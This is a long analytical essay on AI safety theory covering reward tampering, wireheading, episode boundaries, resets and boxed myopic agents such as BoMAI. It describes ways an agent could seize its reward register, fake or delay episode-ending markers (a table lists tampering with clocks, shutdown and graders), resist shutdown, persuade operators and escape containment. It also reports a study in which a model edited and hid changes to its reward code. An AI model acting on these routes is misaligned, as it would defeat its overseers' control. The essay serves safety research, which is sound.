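The diagram depends on a human judgement about what counts as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify this kind of tampering in the standard reinforcement learning formalism, where everything outside the agent is part of the environment's state. Someone first has to interpret part of the environment as the implemented reward function and say how the agent may legitimately affect it.

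Their first remedy changes which version of the grading program the agent consults. Let S(t) be the state of the world at step t, and Θ(t) the grading program's settings at that step. A standard agent maximises the sum of

R(S(t); Θ(t)),

so it can gain by changing Θ. The alternative agent, at step k, maximises the sum of

R(S(t); Θ(k)),

which means that it judges every future state by the program as it stands now. An oracle built this way would judge Monday's outcome by Monday morning's program, and having an operator rewrite the program at noon would gain it nothing.

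Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate the remedy of having the agent judge outcomes by its current reward function. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the reward settings by standing on certain squares. The standard agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. An agent that judges by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its later actions will follow its present reward function, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Removing the motive to tamper can therefore leave a motive to resist correction, depending on how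 the agent plans.

These results require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Real systems can violate these conditions. For example, if other people can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate.

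Judging by the current program does not stop the oracle from feeding that program false prices. To prevent input tampering, Everitt and colleagues propose applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, an idea they credit to Bill Hibbard. An oracle that had corrupted the price feed would know that the feed was wrong, so the corruption would earn it nothing. The method works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the beliefs cover whatever matters to the task. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, but replies that agents without one will fail in simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair reply about inaccurate models, but it does not address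 the case where the oracle's model is accurate and the grading program misinterprets it.

A more ambitious approach treats reward as evidence about what the operators want. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, such an agent's only motive for influencing users' feedback is to make it more informative. They warn that this could still be harmful, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogates a user. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx draws the same contrast between the standard picture, in which the agent both learns from the reward signal and pursues it, and an alternative in which reward signals are observations of a hidden quantity that determines what is valuable.

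### Distal and proximal models of reward

Reward can only teach an agent what people want if the agent can work out what the reward refers to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealised agent can never work this out. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

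In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes the number to the agent. On a distal model of reward, the agent's reward depends on how good the world is, as the box reports it, while on a proximal model it depends on the number the agent receives from the program. The two models agree as long as the camera has a clear view of the box.

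Suppose the box displays 0.4 and someone holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1. Any such experiment favours the proximal model, because the agent learns the result through the channel that the experiment altered. For the Monday oracle, the distal model corresponds to the market and the proximal model to the register. The odds between them stay the same over two hundred ordinary days, but shift towards the register after one day on which somebody overwrites it.

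The argument holds only if the agent thinks of the proximal model and does not start with an overwhelming bias against it. The agent must also stand to gain much more from testing the two models than it loses by testing them, and it must have enough freedom to take control of the channel. An oracle that gives one answer a day and cares only about that day can't gain from an experiment whose benefits come tomorrow, but an operator's mistake could provide the same evidence without any experiment.

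According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the paper concludes that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as one way to avoid this problem, but they have concerns about that approach.

The most important objection is that the argument assumes the agent infers its goal from its observations. An agent that already wants accurate forecasts can learn everything about the register without coming to want a high number in it. Such an agent would learn how the camera works from the episode with the card, but its goal would stay the same.

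### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained networks are likely to care about the world rather than the reward register. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the network need not come to want reward itself. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network has just used to recognise rubbish and steer towards bins. Later the robot may learn that the button causes these updates. By then it wants rubbish in bins, and it can foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

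Training selects for agents that obtain high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

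The argument from equal selection pressure defeats the inference from "training used reward" to "the agent wants reward". It does not establish that the agent wants something else, because it favours neither the register nor the market. To favour the market, Turner needs a further claim about what the network represents early in training, when its values are forming. Turner accepts that if a network already makes decisions by thinking about reward, training could reinforce that habit. The essay also does not analyse the case where developers pretrain a language model before applying reinforcement learning. This gap matters because a language model can learn about rewards and grading programs from text before it ever receives a reward.

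In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. Turner also concedes in the essay that AIXI would take control of its reward, but considers this irrelevant to practical systems. The essay therefore conflicts less with Ring and Orseau, or with Cohen and colleagues, than it first appears to. Their arguments apply to an oracle that explicitly searches for the answer with the highest predicted reward. A network trained by policy gradients might work that way internally, but the update rule doesn't require it to.

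An early experiment showed that such networks can at least learn to tamper. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a language model trained on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code, a setting they had never trained it in. It edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials.

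The set-up was artificial because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden place to write out plans. The result also doesn't establish the motive, since an agent would edit the function if it wanted a high number in the register or if it had picked up a general habit of cheating on tasks. Telling the two apart requires tests designed for the purpose.

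### The actual loss and the computed loss

Supervised learning might seem to avoid the problem, because the loss is just the distance between the model's output and a correct answer, called the label. Suppose the operators ask the oracle for a share's closing price. If it answers 104 and the price closes at 100, the loss is 4.

Wei Dai, who wrote *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, originally argued that an oracle could not hack such a set-up as long as only a secure automatic system saw its output during training. Turner objected that a physical system computes the loss, that the oracle's predictions can affect that system, and that making the grader hard to hack would only recreate the problem of confining an AI that is looking for a way out. Wei Dai asked whether the risk would be much smaller if the output went into a memory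 buffer and a simple formula then compared it with an independently produced label.

Another participant replied that gradient descent would not optimise for hacking the grader, so the real question was what the trained model would be trying to do. An oracle that gave itself a loss of zero would receive no gradient, so training would neither strengthen nor weaken its tendency to hack. In reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, by contrast, a hacked reward of 1 makes the hack more likely next time.

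Wei Dai then distinguished two models that training might produce. One minimises the computed loss, the number that the physical grader outputs, and would replace the 4 with a 0 if it could. The other minimises the actual loss, the real distance between the model's output and the label. Overwriting the grader's output doesn't reduce the actual loss, because 104 is still 4 away from 100. The two models behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so the developers would need another way to tell them apart, such as examining their internals.

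At first this seemed to answer Turner, provided that developers could ensure they got the model that minimises the actual loss. But Wei Dai noticed that the distance between 104 and the label also falls to zero if the label becomes 104. The oracle therefore has a motive to alter the stored record of the closing price if "the label" in its goal means that record, or to move the market if it means the price itself. Either might require breaking out of its box, which may be impossible, but the operators would still be running a system that looked for ways to do it.

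Wei Dai concluded that developers really want a model that minimises the actual loss while acting as though it had no influence on the label, even if it does. If L is the label as it would be if the oracle's answer affected nothing, the desired oracle chooses its output y to minimise the expected value of |y − L|. Forging the record or manipulating the market doesn't change L. This resembles one of Everitt and colleagues' general strategies, making the agent's objective depend on a quantity it can't influence. Wei Dai doubted that training would easily find such a model, calling it "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The model would also perform the same as the other models in training with isolated labels, because the oracle never has any influence to ignore there.

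### What each reading permits before and after 17:00

An oracle that cares about the number in the register at 17:00 on Monday has a motive to seize the register before then. Suppose its honest answers average 0.6, and an attempt to overwrite the register sets it to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it at 0. The oracle makes the attempt whenever q is greater than 0.6. Threatening to shut it down at 18:00 does not deter it, because it places no value on what happens after 17:00. It is also indifferent to lasting harm, so if locking the operators out would protect the number until the deadline, it has no reason to care whether they can get back in on Tuesday.

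A goal about the reward register is bounded in time only if it specifies when the register must hold a high number. An oracle whose goal has no such date would have to guard the register indefinitely, as Ring and Orseau's agent does. Operators who revise stored rewards later also make that date less clear.

An oracle that cares about the number used in the update, rather than the one in the reward register, has slightly different targets to tamper with and a slightly later deadline. If the algorithm subtracts an average of past rewards, and that average is 0.6, a right answer with a reward of 1 gives the update 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The oracle could raise this number to 1 by resetting the stored average to zero, which would gain it nothing if it cared about the register instead.

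If the oracle cares about the world the reward describes, a false number in the register is no use to it, but its goal may last longer than the episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to solve maths problems, with five minutes for each. "Solve the maths problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn, and the model may still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. It might spend its five minutes writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, if it calculated that this made a solution more likely than working on the problem now.

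Training would penalise writing the letter, because it earns no reward in the episode. Suppose working on the problem has a 30% chance of solving it within five minutes, while the letter has no chance in that time but a 50% chance eventually. A model that wants the problem solved, no matter when, writes the letter and gives up an expected reward of 0.3. As with the choice between one point and ten, training corrects the model only if it offers such a trade-off, so Carlsmith suggests deliberately including some early in training and penalising the model when it chooses the later result. But once a model understands that it is in training, it may work on the problem instead, to keep training from changing its goal.

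Some goals about the world are settled by the end of the episode. The accuracy of Monday's forecast is settled at the close of trading, and nothing done on Tuesday can change it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its response to be honest and does not care what the response leads to. That goal does not refer to an episode, but it is satisfied or not as soon as the model has answered. The important question for safety is whether later events can still affect what the agent values. They can in the other two cases, since the maths problem stays open until somebody solves it, and the oracle that maximises its total accuracy still has a stake in Tuesday's question.

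A goal can also include a time limit that differs from the operators'. During training, a model may learn to finish within a certain number of simulated steps, words or keystrokes. Carlsmith points out that these units need not match calendar time, since a simulation can run at different speeds and a user may take days to reply. A model with a budget of 100 keystrokes might treat its task as unfinished long after the operators considered the episode closed. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend past the episode more likely.

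Long-lasting goals can give an agent a new reason to seize the register. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control of the reward button after all, to prevent updates that change its values in ways it would not endorse. The model that wants its maths problem solved next century has this reason, because a later version of itself with different values might abandon the problem. An oracle that wants only Monday's forecast to be accurate does not, because changes to its values after Monday can't affect that forecast.

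## What event ends an episode, and what does a reset leave behind?

A goal about Monday's reward needs an end point. In the formula for the return, the end point is T, but in the oracle's room some physical event has to mark it, and several events on an ordinary Monday could. The oracle takes its only step when it answers in the morning. Trading closes in the afternoon, the machine's clock reaches 17:00, the grading program writes the reward moments later, and the operators shut the process down at 18:00. If these events came in the same order on every training day, training alone does not determine which one the oracle treats as the end.

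Standard theory also leaves the choice open. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that many researchers use to build reinforcement learning environments, and matches the library's functions to parts of the usual mathematical description of an agent and its world. The starting state, observations, transitions and reward all have counterparts in that description, but the function that determines whether a state ends the episode does not. The library includes that function for practical reasons, and the programmer defines when an episode ends.

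### Who controls the end marker

An embedded agent may be able to interfere with any episode marker the programmer adds. The table lists five candidates and what a capable agent could try with each.

| End marker | Who controls it | Delaying it | Hastening it | Faking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | The program that runs the agent | Make one step last a long time | Use up the remaining steps on trivial actions | Overwrite the counter |
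| Clock reading | Whoever sets the machine's clock, often a remote time server | Set the clock back | Set the clock forward | Send the machine a false time signal |
| Physical event, such as the close of trading | The people and machinery that bring it about | Persuade people to hold it up | Persuade people to bring it forward | Forge the message that reports it |
| Shutdown | The operators, and anyone who can cut the power | Talk the operators out of it | Crash the process | Make a running process look stopped |
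| Final reward | The grading program, and anyone who can revise its result | Hold back the data it needs | Trigger the grading early | Make a provisional score look final |

A step count limits how many decisions the agent makes, but not how much time it takes. An agent with 100 steps could use one on a command that runs for a week and still have 99 left. For robots, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) suggests replacing steps with real clock time, which limits the duration but gives the agent a reason to tamper with the clock.

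Whether the oracle gains from changing the machine's clock depends on what it treats as the end of its episode. Suppose that at 16:30 it sets the clock back an hour, so that the grading program runs at 18:00 real time. If its episode ends when the clock reads 17:00, it gains an extra hour to work on the register. But if its episode ends at 17:00 real time, it loses the whole reward, which arrives too late to count.

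A physical event outside the machine is harder to fake, and BoMAI uses one: the episode ends when the door to its sealed room opens. But people usually cause such events, and an oracle can influence people through its answers.

Shutdown is the most worrying marker of the five. If the episode lasts as long as the process runs, an agent that gains from a longer episode has an incentive to resist being switched off, even though its objective covers only that episode.

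One advantage of ending the episode when the reward becomes final is that nothing the agent values is left afterwards. But this also gives the oracle a reason to care when grading happens. If the company it named is leading at noon and the oracle expects that company to slip, the oracle would prefer the grading program to run at noon. And if operators can regrade a transcript and revise its score, there is no fixed date when the reward becomes final.

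### Paying an agent to stay or to leave

Being able to move the end marker matters only if the agent gains from moving it. A small constant in the reward can be enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task, which it can do at any step, and the episode ends when it finishes or after 100 steps. There is no discounting. The designers add 0.1 to the reward at every step, so finishing at step n brings a total of

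1 + 0.1n.

Suppose an episode ends when the agent finishes a task or reaches step 100, and the designers give it 1 for finishing and 0.1 for every step. Finishing at step n then earns a total of 1 + 0.1n, which is 1.1 at step 1 and 11 at step 100, so the agent idles for 99 steps and then does the task. If the designers subtract 0.1 at every step instead, the total is 1 − 0.1n, which is 0.9 at step 1 and −9 at step 100, so the agent finishes as soon as it can.

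The penalty on each step pushes the agent to end the episode sooner, whether or not it does the task, though the designers may have wanted it only to do the task faster. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for doing the task and loses 0.1 points per step. If doing the task properly takes 20 steps, the agent's total is 1 − 2 = −1. If it can instead crash and end the episode after one step, its total is −0.1, so an agent that maximizes its total reward will crash.

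Only steep discounting removes the agent's incentive to idle. With the 0.1 bonus, finishing now is worth 1.1, and waiting one step before finishing is worth 0.1 + 1.1γ. The agent waits whenever γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and researchers commonly use 0.99.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the best policy prolong the episode, and subtracting a large enough constant makes it end the episode as fast as possible. This happens because learning algorithms treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero, so the agent compares zero with the rewards it would get by continuing.

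Pardo and colleagues saw this kind of idling in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward and a small bonus for staying upright. One version, trained without discounting or any information about the time left, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

The same bias can appear when nobody chose the constant. In imitation learning, an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert, and a trained classifier decides how expert-like each action is. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common formula for this reward can never be negative. In their three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for reaching the goal and close to zero for stepping back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77. An agent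 that steps back once and repeats the first move before going on to the goal earns about 1.06, so it learns to go in circles instead of copying the expert's direct route. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, and agents trained with it tend to finish too early.

Such a bias is easy to miss when it suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, therefore uses a pair of tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

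If designers add a constant c to every reward, De Asis and colleagues recommend adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c at the last step. The constant then contributes the same discounted total whenever the episode ends. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the last step gets an extra 1, so a one-step episode gains 1 and a two-step episode gains 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. They prove that this correction preserves the ranking of policies.

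The correction deals only with constants. An oracle that earns a point for each message that satisfies its user still has a reason to keep the user talking, because it can earn more in a longer conversation. But if the episode ends at 17:00 by a clock that the oracle can't affect, and it receives a bonus of 0.1 a minute whatever it does, the bonus has no effect on its choices. An agent has a reason to change the length of an episode only if its reward depends on that length and it can influence the end marker.

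### Termination and truncation

Towers and colleagues separate two ways for an episode to stop. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure. Truncation depends on time: the episode could have continued, but somebody decided to stop it. The learning algorithm should treat the two differently. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, and adjust it towards a target after each step. If the last step brings reward r and leads to state s′, the targets are:

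- after termination: r
- after truncation: r + γv(s′)

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and v(s′) = 50, the target is 1 if the algorithm treats the cutoff as a terminal state and 50.5 if it adds the discounted value of s′. The algorithm can estimate rewards beyond the cutoff because other episodes pass through similar states with time remaining.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends first. If the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, so it finishes more slowly and safely.

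Pardo and colleagues recommend the first target for tasks that really end at the time limit, and the second for tasks where the limit is only a convenience of training. They describe a small problem in which the two targets lead to different policies. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. If the episode terminates after T steps, the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump. If the limit is only a truncation, and γ = 0.99, state B is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so jumping is worth 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98 and the best policy is never to jump.

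An episode-bounded oracle behaves like the agent that jumps. It will take a gain at 16:59 that causes trouble at 17:01, as the agent with the button does. Training with the truncation target would make it more careful about the state in which it leaves the world, but only by giving it an incentive to influence what happens after the deadline, which the designers wanted to remove. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat time limits as terminations when the task has no natural end, but designers of a bounded oracle would want to do so on purpose.

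The choice of target can matter more than the length of the episodes. When the researchers trained the hopping robot in 300-step episodes that ended in termination, and let it see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish". With the truncation target, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Somebody who knew only the episode length would have badly underestimated the time span its behaviour suited.

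To an agent that can't tell how much time is left, an episode seems to end at random. Pardo and colleagues note that if such an agent stays in its starting state throughout an episode of T steps, it sees a 1/T chance of the episode ending at each step. With T = 100, this has the same effect on its plans as a discount factor of 0.99. The agent gives later rewards gradually less weight, but never zero, even though the training code ends the episode at a fixed step.

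A grid world shows all three cases. One goal is worth 50 and another is worth 20, each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and all three agents have episodes of at most three steps. An agent that sees the remaining time heads for the closest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent that can't see the time always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't get there in time. An agent trained with the truncation target heads for the most rewarding goal, however far away it is.

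### Why the length matters

Carlsmith considers training on month-long episodes, so that the updates depend on what an action has caused a month later. A model that seeks reward on the episode then has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. Few such attempts could succeed within five minutes, so an episode-bounded agent behaves more like one with long-term ambitions as episodes get longer.

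Mallen describes a more extreme case, in which an agent treats its entire deployment as one episode. A deployment can last for years, and it ends when the developers withdraw the model. The agent therefore has enough time to benefit from a takeover within the episode, and a reason to delay the shutdown that ends it.

Carlsmith also stresses that a month is still very different from a trillion years. A model that openly gives up reward this month to benefit distant galaxies in the far future loses reward in training, just as it would with five-minute episodes. So the basic argument against goals that extend past the episode applies equally to long and short episodes.

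Even so, Carlsmith suspects that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, and those habits could be useful for pursuing a long-term goal. Carlsmith also has an intuition, which he calls hazy, that a model used to planning for a month is more likely to start planning indefinitely than one used to planning for five minutes. An appeal to simplicity doesn't obviously support this intuition, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

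In these arguments, the designers set the length of the episode. But if the agent can delay the end marker, that length holds only if the agent leaves the marker alone. For example, an oracle whose episode ends at shutdown might have a nominal limit of five minutes and still find a month-long plan worthwhile, if it can postpone the shutdown within those five minutes.

### What survives a reset

Gymnasium's reset function puts a simulated game into a fresh starting state with one command. For a deployed system, "reset" can mean at least three interventions, each of which leaves much in place.

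| What the operators reset | What returns to an earlier state | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The environment, if it is a simulation | Everything inside the simulator | The weights, the agent's memory, outside files, people's beliefs |
| The agent's memory or context | The conversation and any working notes held in it | The weights, saved files and notes, the register, people's beliefs, the market |
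| The weights | Whatever later training had taught the network | Saved files and notes, the register, people's beliefs, the market |

The physical register survives even if the next run overwrites the number in it. Suppose that on Monday the oracle persuades an operator to replace the grading program with a more generous one. On Tuesday the operators become suspicious and reload last week's weights. This removes whatever Monday's training added to the oracle, but the generous grading program is still running, and the operator may still think the change was a good idea.

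Developers often arrange for information to survive a reset, because a system that forgets everything is less useful. A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that, in long projects, each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's solution is to have each session of a coding agent leave files for the next. Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory in which the model Claude can create, read, change and delete files that persist between conversations, so clearing the context does not delete them.

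Some traces survive a reset without anyone intending it. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a short online post, discusses an Anthropic report on a test in which AI agents search the web. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. As agents with separate contexts repeatedly ran the test on the same web, their queries left fragments of their searches in the addresses of these pages. The post compares these traces to the scent trails ants use to coordinate.

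An episode-bounded agent has no motive to leave notes for later runs, but it does have a motive to use whatever it finds. If Monday's oracle leaves the register unlocked as a side effect of its scheme, Tuesday's oracle can exploit that even though neither cares about the other's reward. Bounding the oracle's values removes one reason for effects to pass between episodes, but which effects pass depends on what the operators reset.

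### Physical worlds do not reset themselves

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the usual benchmarks, which reset the environment between trials, with the continual, non-episodic world in which people and animals learn. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) notes that training still takes extensive human effort to reset the robot and its surroundings.

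In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train the agent to do its own resets. It learns one policy for the task and a second for returning to the starting state. It also learns to estimate how well the second policy would do from any state, and uses that estimate to abandon an attempt that is about to lead somewhere it can't come back from. This greatly reduced the number of manual resets in their experiments. It also means that the agent sets the starting conditions for its next episode. This is convenient for a robot arm, but an oracle that cared about later episodes could use it to give itself a better start.

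Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when agents learn without resets in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm moves an object on a table and can't retrieve it once it goes over the edge. As the researchers moved the target closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets. It stayed at zero for agents with resets. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. The object left the table as often as before, but no run ended with it out of reach, so the earlier failures depended on the fall being permanent.

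If each step carries a chance ε of an irreversible mistake, an agent has a (1 − ε)^t chance of avoiding one for t steps. With ε = 0.001, it completes a 100-step episode without such a mistake about 90% of the time, and after a failure the next episode starts afresh. Over 10,000 steps without a reset, its chance of avoiding a permanent mistake is about 1 in 20,000.

Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that agents without resets are inevitably trapped if they can't completely avoid such hazards. That holds if the risk at each step stays above some fixed level, but learning can lower that risk. Yang and colleagues' method, which plans with a learned world model, often got stuck while exploring in a simpler navigation task. It eventually found a fast route across the trap, and its final policy never got stuck.

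Predicting damage isn't always enough to prevent it. The researchers also trained a safety monitor for a pushing task in which a cube starts near the edge, already sliding outwards. The monitor predicted falls very accurately, but in the hardest setting they report, the cube still fell in about 95% of runs, with or without the monitor's intervention, because the arm could not reach round to block it.

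The agents with resets had a clean record because the simulator can restart from a saved state. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that real robots can't restore arbitrary states. The operators of the Monday oracle can restart its program and reload its weights, but they can't restore the market's Monday-morning prices or make traders forget the forecast.

### Does the agent's concern stop at a leaky boundary?

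If effects pass from one episode to the next, an agent might come to care about them. Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym test environments, has tentatively predicted that episode boundaries will be "weak and permeable" and probably obsolete at some point. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Hubinger suggests that an agent might carry its per-step discounting past the boundary. Its values, as well as its effects, would then extend into later episodes.

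How much weight this gives to later episodes depends on what the agent counts as a step. Take γ = 0.99. If a step is a minute, a reward eight hours past the boundary has a weight of about 0.008. But the Monday oracle takes one step a day and does not run overnight. Tuesday's reward is then only one step away and has a weight of 0.99, and all later days together can be worth up to

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99

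times the highest daily reward. If the designers used no discounting within the episode, which is common when episodes are short, carrying the same rule past the boundary would give every later episode full weight.

Hubinger had first suggested that far-sighted agents might be more natural or easier for training to find, even if training does not reward far-sightedness. Wei Dai doubted this, because a network that looks beyond the episode probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it looks. Gradient descent on the current episode's loss would then keep adjusting those parameters until the network ignored later episodes.

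Hubinger answered with the point about discounting. Wei Dai repeated the objection and asked why designers could not also set the discount factor to zero within the episode, so that nothing would carry over. A zero discount factor would suit an oracle that gives one answer per episode, but not an agent that has to plan over several steps.

As with the choice between one point and ten, gradient descent can correct an agent's concern for later episodes only if that concern sometimes lowers its reward in the current one. This can happen only if the agent's actions in one training episode affect later ones. The worrying case is therefore an oracle trained on historical questions that its answers can't affect, then deployed in a live market, where its answers affect the next day's question for the first time.

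Wei Dai's objection also assumes that the loss covers only the current episode. If the designers treat 17:00 as a truncation, the target includes γv(s′), and the update itself reinforces answers that leave the oracle in a good position after 17:00. Operators who want gradient descent to shorten the oracle's horizon would have to treat the deadline as a termination and include training episodes in which the oracle can influence the next day by giving up some reward in the present one. A simulated market would let them do this without giving an untested oracle influence over a real one.

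## Can the intended boundary be built into the agent's model of the world?

Designers who train a neural network can only hope that it learns to ignore everything after 17:00. A theorist who defines an agent mathematically can choose both what the agent maximises and which theories of the world it finds plausible at the start. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, make both choices in designing BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI is meant to be "unambitious", meaning that it has no use for power over the outside world.

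### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. At each step, BoMAI displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. The operator can press a button at any time to end the episode and then open the door. If five steps remain, the computer records an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each of them before the door opens. A time limit keeps the episode from lasting forever. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

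At step j of episode i, BoMAI maximises the expected sum of the episode's remaining rewards, r(i, j) + … + r(i, m−1). It calculates this expectation from a world-model, which is a complete theory of how replies and rewards depend on its actions and on past events. It starts with a prior probability for each of infinitely many world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans the whole episode as if that model were true.

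In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability falls towards zero over time. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 online post about an earlier draft, Cohen explains that BoMAI doesn't explore by itself because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that brings reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy. Meeting this assumption requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the agent.

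If the Monday oracle worked in this room, nobody could trade on its forecast before the reward was final. But the closing prices would have to come from outside, so the operator could reward the forecast only for how convincing it looked. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer.

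The safety argument rests on a causal diagram. BoMAI's actions affect the room, including the operator. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes, when the operator leaves and returns. By then the rewards for episode i already exist, so an action in episode i can't affect them through the outside world. It can affect the rewards of episode i + 1 that way, but BoMAI doesn't count those.

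The chain is missing only if the walls hold. Cohen's design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. To type, the operator reaches up and blocks laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and, in the version Cohen described in the post's comments, blows up the whole structure. One commenter objected that a superintelligent system might understand physics better than its designers and find a channel they didn't know about. Cohen thought this extremely unlikely for a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy. Both were estimating what physics allows, which can't be determined by analyzing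 the algorithm.

### The reward in the memory cell

Even if the walls are perfect, the diagram describes the real world, whereas BoMAI plans with a model it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out a flaw in their own argument. When the door opens, the rewards are only "set in silicon", meaning they are stored in computer memory that somebody could alter later.

Two world-models can differ in what they treat as BoMAI's reward. In the typed-reward model, it is the number the operator types, and in the stored-reward model, it is the number a particular memory cell holds a year later. If nobody ever tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI observes, so the odds between them never change, as with the oracle's 200 ordinary days. If the stored-reward model starts out more probable, BoMAI then keeps planning with it.

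In a ten-step episode where honest work would earn 6 points, BoMAI could then look for a text that persuades the operator to go home and start a program that will eventually set all ten cells to 1. Under the stored-reward model, this raises the episode's total from 6 to 10. BoMAI's objective gives no weight to later episodes, and it has applied its formula correctly. It maximises the rewards labelled i, but in its model that label refers to a physical object that outlasts the episode. This is again the difference between the register and the world, except that here the register can still be changed after the episode ends.

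Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour. The agent's behaviour also depends on which of several equally accurate models it prefers, and because the evidence does not distinguish between them, that preference depends only on its prior.

### A prior that freezes the outside world

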